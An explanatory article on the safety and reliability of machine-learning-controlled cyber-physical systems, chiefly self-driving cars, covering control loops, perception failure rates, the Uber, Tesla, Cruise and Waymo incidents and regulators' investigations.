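# Safety and reliability of AI-controlled cyber-physical systems

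## How AI controls physical machines

A cyber-physical system is a machine or installation in which computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include cars with cruise control, drones, power grids and traffic lights. For decades engineers built these systems around control rules that they wrote by hand and could analyse on paper. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than any earlier program. Since then, engineers have increasingly used machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from training on data. In a neural network, training adjusts the strength of the connections between layers of simple computing units. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists self-driving vehicles, avionics, traffic control and unmanned aircraft among the uses of machine learning in cyber-physical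 systems.

Companies have deployed these systems quickly, and people have died in crashes involving them. The engineer Yasser Shoukry called their safety and reliability "still an under-studied problem" in the abstract of the National Science Foundation *CAREER* project he led from 2019. Is that still true, and how much can simulation, mathematical proof, road statistics and other evidence show about whether such a machine is safe?

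### The control loop

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a sensible distance from the one ahead on a motorway. Ordinary cars have had it since the 1990s, mostly without machine learning, so it shows the control loop in a simple form.

The loop begins with sensors. A radar behind the bumper sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes, a camera records the scene, and wheel sensors measure the car's own speed. The perception system turns these readings into a description of the surroundings, such as one car in the same lane, 40 metres ahead, moving at 28 metres per second. Prediction extends that description a few seconds into the future, in the crudest case by assuming that the car in front will hold its speed. The controller compares the description with the goal and computes a command. Actuators (the motor, brakes and steering) carry out the command. They act on what engineers call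 the plant, the physical process under control, which here is the moving car with its mass and tyres. As the car responds, the gap changes, the sensors register the new gap, and the loop repeats many times a second.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the designers want a gap of 5 metres plus whatever distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that comes to 50 metres. The measured gap is 40, and the car in front is 2 metres per second slower. A simple controller could set the acceleration as

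acceleration = 0.1 × (measured gap − desired gap) + 0.5 × (speed of car in front − own speed)

which gives 0.1 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2 metres per second squared, an ordinary touch of the brakes. A fraction of a second later the controller repeats the sum with fresh measurements.

This repetition, known as feedback, lets the loop correct for some disturbances that the program does not describe. If the road tips downhill, the gap shrinks, the sensors register the change and the controller brakes harder, although the program contains no information about hills. Feedback does not correct measurement errors, because the controller relies on the measured gap to regulate the real one. If the radar always reads 10 metres too long, the car settles 10 metres too close to the one in front, and a better controller only makes it settle there more exactly. If perception misses the car in front altogether,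 the cruise control has no gap to regulate and accelerates to its set speed. Delay is also harmful. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 15 metres during a half-second delay between sensing and braking.

### Where the learned parts sit

Industry mostly uses two classical kinds of controller. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a number that an engineer has tuned. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to find the sequence of commands that should give the best results over the next few seconds within stated limits, carries out the first command, then repeats the calculation. In both cases an engineer can write down the rule and, if the model describes the plant well, can often prove that the loop will settle.

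In a modular self-driving system, the stages of the loop remain separate programs, and learning is used mainly in the early stages. People label millions of images ("pedestrian", "lorry"), and training adjusts a network's parameters, which may number in the billions, until its outputs closely match the labels. Another network, trained on recorded traffic, may handle prediction. A planner then chooses a path and a speed using written rules, learning or a mixture of the two, and a PID or model predictive controller often still steers the car. The interface between the stages is useful because investigators can check after a crash whether the pedestrian was on the list of objects that perception passed to the planner. However, the interface also loses information. An entry such as "pedestrian, 30 metres, standing" omits that the pedestrian is looking at her phone, and the planner cannot recover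 that detail.

An end-to-end design replaces most of these stages with one network, which takes in camera images and outputs a path or the steering and pedal commands directly. Its designers train it largely on recordings of human driving. Training can then tune every part of the network to improve the driving, and the network can use details that a hand-made list would leave out. But investigators may have no list to consult. The National Academies point out that engineers cannot inspect the internals of a large network to find gaps and errors in what it has learned. Many real designs fall in between. They use a large network that also outputs a list of objects, and they check its commands against some written rules.

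Reinforcement learning replaces the controller itself. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty after each, and adjusts itself to maximize the total reward over time. The result is a policy, or control law, which is a function from the observed state to an action and takes the place of the formula above in the control loop. For the following car, the designers might reward a gap near the desired one, with a small penalty for harsh braking and a large one for a collision. They would do most of the training in a simulator, since trial and error on a real motorway would cause crashes. The reward only approximates what the designers want, and the simulator only approximates real driving. If the penalty for harsh braking is too high, the best-scoring policy may be one that brakes gently and occasionally hits the car in front. If the simulated brakes grip better than the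 real ones, the policy will brake too late on the road.

A learned controller is a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error. The modular car with a PID controller at the lowest level does not strictly have one, but learning still affects how it is controlled, because the PID controller acts on whatever numbers the learned perception system supplies.

### Safety and its neighbours

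Engineers define safety in terms of risk. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as closing fast on a stationary lorry. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The simplest calculation multiplies the two, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor injury can carry the same risk. The National Academies, adapting an international guide, treat a system as safe once its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. Safety is therefore a matter of degree, and deciding what risk is acceptable takes a judgement that measuring the machine cannot supply. The Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a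 fatal accident.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. A reliable system is not necessarily safe, because a controller that carries out a badly chosen rule without a fault may still kill someone. An unreliable system can also be harmless, such as a car that will not start. Often, though, a failure of reliability creates a hazard. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* relays Chinese media reports that more than 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese company Baidu, stalled on the streets of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Stopping is usually the safe response when a machine has a problem, but so many taxis stopping at once in live traffic stranded their passengers and blocked other people's way. Local police attributed the stoppage to a probable system fault.

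Learned components appear far less reliable than the systems safety engineers are used to. The National Academies compared a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers require of critical subsystems. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of photographs misjudged and the second is a rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation. A single bad frame also need not matter, since a car's cameras record the same pedestrian in dozens of frames. But errors in successive frames are seldom independent, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame because of an odd coat or a low sun may well miss the same pedestrian in the next.

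Security means protection against deliberate harm, so a system that is safe in ordinary use can still be insecure. An attacker might break into the software over a network or jam a sensor. Learned perception adds another vulnerability. Researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the difference, and AlexNet classified the altered image as an ostrich.

The operating domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which designers intend a system to work. Operators change it over time. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took its cars off the freeways in 2026 and began to put them back at the end of July, more than two months later.

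Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which the model is used. It can occur even within the system's operating domain. A scene can fit the description "city streets, dry, by day" and still resemble nothing in the training data, for example because it includes a pedestrian in a chicken costume. The National Academies explain that the limits of the training data are hard to define because a camera image consists of so many numbers that every new image is far from every old one, and existing methods have difficulty telling whether the training data cover it. A control loop can also cause distribution shift. A small steering error moves the car towards the edge of its lane, and recordings of competent drivers contain few views from there.

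### Who is driving

SAE International, the engineering society whose scale the industry uses, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Two of them matter most. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must supervise at all times. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) belongs here in spite of its name, and Tesla itself states that the software does not make the car autonomous, as UA.News' *Tesla net profit falls 43% in Q3 2026* reports. At Level 4, or automated driving, the system does all the driving within its operating domain, with no human ready to take over. (Level 3 lets the driver look away until the car asks for help. Level 5 would work everywhere.)

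The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. A car that goes a thousand kilometres without a mistake is still Level 2 if its design relies on somebody watching for mistakes. A Level 4 car has nobody on board ready to take the wheel, but remote staff often help it to get moving again. According to Hubbard's account of the state regulator's data, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about 4 times per 100 rides.

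### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. According to the French technology site Clubic, its fleet has more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo claims far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over that distance. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). In March 2026 the company announced on X that it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities, up from 50,000 in May 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, a record for the state.

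Tesla's driverless fleet is much younger. Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026) reports that 803 Tesla robotaxis were on the public register in Texas on 18 October, and that Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a supervisor by the end of September, less than a hundredth of Waymo's distance. Tesla has also offered unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa since July, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*.

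The weekly figure for China is older. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless Apollo Go rides in the first quarter, or about 250,000 a week. After the stoppage in Wuhan, the authorities suspended Baidu's service there and stopped issuing new Level 4 permits anywhere in China. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that they were allowing new permits again. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported a footprint of 30 cities worldwide and 34 million autonomous kilometres but no total for rides, so the effect of the suspension on weekly traffic is hard to judge. Not all the autonomous kilometres in these releases were driverless; of the 330 million that Baidu had counted by May, about two thirds were fully driverless. Its competitor Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and planned to have 3,500 by the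 end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*.

Supervised driving software is far more common than robotaxis. Tesla counted 1.74 million active users of Full Self-Driving at the end of September 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier. The count includes monthly subscriptions and purchases but not free trials, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l’utile crolla del 43%*. Teslas whose safety depends on an attentive owner therefore outnumber the robotaxis of Waymo, Tesla and Pony.ai combined by more than 200 to one. Other manufacturers also sell Level 2 systems.

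It is hard to count how many drones and city systems are controlled by AI. Delivery drones carry parcels and medicines, and inspection drones photograph power lines and bridges. In many of them, a PID controller keeps the aircraft level while a learned perception system looks for wires or a clear place to land, but aviation registers do not record how much of a drone's behaviour was learned. Similarly, traffic signals sold as "AI" may use a camera to count cars for a conventional timing program, or a learned controller that sets the green times itself. The National Academies class traffic lights, power grids, gas pipelines and water treatment as safety-critical systems, and describe machine learning as being explored in many such fields. In utilities, machine learning is often used to forecast demand or flag faults, while a human operator or a classical controller operates the switches and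 valves.

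## Perception errors and how they become crashes

Perception errors can affect braking when the system misses an object, misclassifies it, or identifies it correctly too late. Misclassification often leads to a wrong predicted path, because prediction software has different rules for lorries, cyclists and traffic cones. A single bad frame seldom matters, so the danger depends on how often brief errors persist.

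### From accuracy to failure rate

The National Academies cite an accuracy of 97.0 percent on ImageNet for the best vision program. The figure, from a 2019 paper by Tan and Le, is generous because it counts a photograph as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. With a single guess, the program scored about 84 percent. Comparing these results with the target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour requires converting frames into hours, and the answer depends almost entirely on what is assumed about how errors follow one another.

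Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the network misses the object ahead in 3 percent of them, or 1,080 frames an hour. Suppose also that only ten misses in a row, lasting a full second, are dangerous. If each miss is independent of the one before, the probability of ten in a row is 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 36,000 chances an hour, this happens about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour. That rate is about fifty times better than the target, so if misses were independent, even a mediocre network would be good enough for an airliner.

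The result no longer holds if the misses are linked. If just one missed frame in a million starts a lasting miss, because whatever caused it is still in view, lasting misses occur at a rate of about 10⁻³ per hour, or one in roughly 900 hours. That is a million times the target rate. The link could easily be stronger. If the chance of missing the next frame after a miss is 90 percent, while the overall share of missed frames stays at 3 percent, the misses come in about 108 runs an hour, averaging ten frames each, and about 42 of those runs last a second or more. The network has the same 97 percent accuracy in all three calculations.

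The same multiplication can be applied to two sensors. If a camera and a radar each fail for one second in every 1,000 hours, for unrelated reasons, their failures overlap about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, just inside the target. But if one in a hundred of the camera's failures has a cause that also disables the radar, or the software that merges their data, the combined failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times the target. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Fleets have the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of cars running the same network will all tend to fail in the same unusual scene.

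### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses.

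The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor fault during the trip, and the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

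| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path | Continues at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between still and along the next lane | Continues |
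| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continues |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her; already slowing for a turn |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Supervisor takes the wheel at 63 km/h |

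Much of the failure was in how the software got from the second column to the third. To predict a path, Uber's software combined an object's class with its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. Two successive positions would have shown that Herzberg was moving sideways towards the car's lane. Without them, the software used a standard goal for each class. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were, and neither goal involved crossing the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

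The wrong label alone need not have led to Herzberg's death. Even if the system had mistaken her for a bicycle, knowing that she was crossing the road at walking pace would have been enough reason to brake. Uber's ordinary limits allowed the car to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, with the braking increasing by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, the car needed 42 metres to stop within those limits, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at the speed it was travelling. The radar had detected Herzberg 3.5 seconds before the last point at which the car could have started braking and still stopped in time.

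The software finally placed the pedestrian in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had defined this as an emergency, in which the car suppressed braking for one second, or until the supervisor intervened, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The car did not alert the supervisor when that second began. Afterwards it would brake to the maximum only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake simply to make an unavoidable collision less severe. By the same rough arithmetic, if braking had reached 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the emergency, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h instead of 63.

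Uber told the NTSB that it had suppressed braking for fear of false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre for a hazard that did not exist. The fear was reasonable. Suppose a real emergency arises once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the software wrongly detects one in a single frame per million. At 36,000 frames an hour, that produces a false emergency about every 28 hours, or about 360 for each real one. Needless hard braking is dangerous when traffic is close behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed needless braking. Uber relied on a human operator to respond to real emergencies, but she had been looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment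 as a contributing factor.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for ranking conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

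After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's class changes, and to brake fully even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a scene its engineers already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

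### Glare, fog and dust

In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the person, but later stages of the system did not use the measurement properly. In the crashes that led US regulators to investigate Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the problem started earlier, with the camera image.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving struck and killed Johna Story, aged 71, on an Arizona highway. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that she had stepped out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare, and that the Tesla hit her at high speed. It was the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Fortune (2024) reports that the crash happened in Rimrock and that the car was a 2021 Model Y. Story's daughter sued, and Tesla settled on undisclosed terms, according to The Next Web's *Tesla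 settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit*.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 based on four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or presses for a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 cars and lists six more incidents for analysis.

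The investigation centres on what NHTSA calls degradation detection, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, the car had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

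A system that can detect when its view is poor can slow down or call for help, and researchers have built monitors that estimate a network's uncertainty for this purpose. Detection is hard because a camera blinded by glare still delivers an image and the network still turns it into a description, so a washed-out patch of road can produce the same output as an empty one. Glare also lasts for many frames, so the errors it causes are linked. The supervising driver is meant to be a safeguard, but the sun may be shining into the driver's eyes too, and human drivers had already crashed at the place where Story died.

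Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it filed its report on the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA's finding concerns how the system fails, but nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not show how often it fails. Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. There is also no public figure for how far these cars have driven in fog or against a low sun, so nobody can yet tell from these cases whether the software does worse than an unaided driver in the same conditions.

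NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, addresses the same trade-off that led Uber to suppress braking. The agency asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert makes false warnings less annoying, but drivers are more likely to miss real ones.

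Regulators investigate false alarms as well as missed detections. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) concerns 32 reports of Daimler trucks whose emergency braking responded to false alarms. Yet the agency closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because drivers had faced little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The harm from a false alarm thus varies a good deal with the vehicle, the traffic and how hard the brakes come on, and a manufacturer needs to know that harm before choosing how readily the car should brake.

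### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo and most other robotaxi companies add radar and lidar. Radar is unaffected by sun glare, and its radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than visible light does. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, and it measures distance directly, whereas a camera system has to infer it. The National Academies suggest both as safeguards for when camera-based recognition fails.

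The Tempe crash allows a direct but imperfect comparison of radar and cameras. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the forward camera video only about 2 seconds before. A person could probably have seen more than the video shows, since investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than in the recording. The video also does not show what a good modern network could extract from the raw camera data. Still, the radar detected her more than three seconds before she appears in the video, and the car needed only about two seconds to stop.

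Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that ordinary radar makes the car less safe because its readings sometimes conflict with the cameras'. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose between them. A radar that often picks up harmless echoes will make the car brake unnecessarily or lead its designers to ignore it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes messages in which Musk told the editor of a trade site that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Cameras are also cheap, which matters to a company that wants to equip millions of cars.

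The Tempe crash also gives some support to the argument for using one kind of sensor. The software first lost information when the lidar took over from the radar. The radar had estimated Herzberg's speed, but when the lidar registered an unknown object 0.4 seconds later, the software treated it as new, with no history or velocity. A car with one kind of sensor would not need this handover. But the fault was in how Uber merged the measurements, and according to Uber, its engineers fixed it without removing a sensor.

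Musk conceded in the same messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek's editor answered that high-resolution radars had existed for years. Both sides therefore agree that a good enough second sensor helps, but disagree about whether the radars on sale are good enough. A company could measure this by running the same software with and without radar on the same roads and counting both the missed hazards and the false alarms.

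Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek concludes that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, since the contents are not public. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to supply the tests and correspondence behind the document.

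Tesla says better software has reduced the weaknesses of cameras. In 2025 it announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for a version that Tesla began to distribute in November 2026. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions for this version, but Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* points out that the company did not explain how it calculated the figure. Neither claim comes with a published test in fog, dust or low sun.

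Comparing the crash records of Waymo's and Tesla's fleets reveals little about their sensors, because the fleets also differ in their maps, operating domains and remote staff. For poor visibility, the evidence favours adding a second kind of sensor. The physics is well understood, NHTSA has documented crashes in the conditions where cameras are weak, and Musk accepts the principle. NHTSA has not published an estimate of how many crashes radar would have prevented in the nine cases, so that number is unknown.

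### Deliberate interference

Unlike weather, an attacker can search for the rare scene that causes a lasting miss, then build it. Researchers have found this easy in laboratories and have repeatedly altered road signs so that a network misread them but a person would not. Laboratory success doesn't establish that the same tricks work on cars sold to the public.

Researchers have caused perception errors in Teslas by making small changes to roads and signs. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* that a few small marks on a road surface had led a Model S into the oncoming lane. In 2020 Povolny and Trivedi, of the security company McAfee, altered a 35 mph sign so slightly that a driver might not notice, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85. The car began to accelerate before the tester braked. A newer version of the same supplier's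 camera read the sign correctly, so the weakness was specific to one generation of equipment.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie, Sato and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of commercial cars. The test applied published attacks that had succeeded against academic networks to the sign-reading systems of production vehicles. The attacks could make one function of one system fail every time, but most did not carry over, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier papers suggested.

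This is partly because many commercial systems store a sign once they have recognised it and keep displaying it until the car has passed the place where it applies. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attacker has to fool the network in every frame as the car approaches, because a single correct reading is enough to store the sign. Uber's software lacked this protection because it discarded earlier information each time a label changed. However, memory can also help an attacker who wants a car to register a sign that does not exist. The attacker may need to fool the system only briefly, because it then retains the false sign as it would a real one.

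Adding lidar means an attacker needs different methods, but attacks are still possible. Sato, Hayakawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) tested nine lidar models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Defences in newer models defeated the most recent existing method of making objects disappear, but the researchers found another method that worked on them. They tested sensors and object detectors, whereas a complete robotaxi could also check the lidar against its cameras and radar. That check is useful only to the extent that the attacker cannot deceive all three together, which again depends on whether their failures are independent.

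## Driving decisions in situations the designers did not foresee

An automated car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Better sensors would not have helped much, because the system had already detected the hazard.

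The planner in a self-driving car typically generates many candidate paths, adds up penalties for each (for discomfort, delay, broken rules and the risk of a collision) and picks the path with the lowest total. Engineers set these penalties by hand or train them on recorded driving, so they suit situations that somebody anticipated or a car recorded. In an unusual situation, the path with the lowest total may be a bad one. Two rules may conflict in a way nobody checked, or the planner may be working from a wrong record of what just happened.

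### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the woman in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned and later closed. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. Then it pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

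The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash and found no fault in the sensors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the woman fell out of the lidar's view, and the software classified the frontal collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over to the kerb. The software also misjudged the car's position and did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Fox Business reports that a camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view until the car finally stopped, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked her. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, the car could have made an emergency stop in place, but it moved off at 12.4 km/h.

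Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a live lane can cause another. Engineers call the goal a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the car should reach when it cannot safely continue. In this case, the software had misidentified the collision as one for which pulling over was suitable.

Better perception might have prevented the dragging, but so might a simpler rule. Cruise said the software classified the collision as a side impact "with the pedestrian", so the system had registered that it had hit a person. The safety engineer Philip Koopman suggested in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that after such a crash a car should wait for a remote human to confirm that it can move. The car would block a lane for a while, but the rule would work even when the software had misjudged where the person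 was.

Accounts differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, and Cruise called the impact unavoidable. Koopman argues that the car could have avoided it in several ways, but that its programming could not recognise that another car was about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane. The two positions are partly compatible, since Exponent's conclusion could be true of the software Cruise had built even if a better design would have slowed down earlier.

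Cruise then failed to tell some regulators about the dragging. Its early communications said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents reviewed by Bloomberg News and described in Fortune (2024). Yet Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the remote-assistance contractors seem to have known of the dragging almost immediately, and that the company's crisis team worked it out early the next morning. Cruise played, or tried to play, officials a video that included the pull-over. Transmission problems kept some of them from seeing that part, and Cruise staff did not mention it, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

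California's Department of Motor Vehicles claimed that the video it saw showed only part of the accident. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, as Luu recounts. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the review was limited, because Quinn Emanuel also represented General Motors and its report barely covers the two companies' dealings with each other. He also noted that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA, due 30 days after the crash.

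### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the cause to a conflict between rules. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. That rule had done no known harm around stopped buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, the system sometimes judged that the car was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

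An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone changing the rule itself. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 5 to passing a stopped school bus, and assigns waiting a penalty of 20 times the estimated probability that the bus is waiting for the car to move. If that estimate is 0.1, the penalty for waiting is 2 and the car stays where it is. If new prediction software raises the estimate to 0.4, the penalty for waiting is 8 and the car passes the bus. Waymo fixed this by no longer letting the system prioritize clearing the way over remaining stationary for the bus.

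On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus as children got off nearby, and turned left around it. Local television showed a video, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it would comply in an email headed *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Waymo refused and said its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

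Waymo installed that update on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By the time it filed the recall on 10 December, it considered the fault fixed. It linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. But at least four of the Austin violations came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

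In one of the later violations, on 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children, and was the first vehicle to do so. Other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo's software sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November fix might not have prevented this even if it worked as intended. People were driving the five other vehicles that passed the bus.

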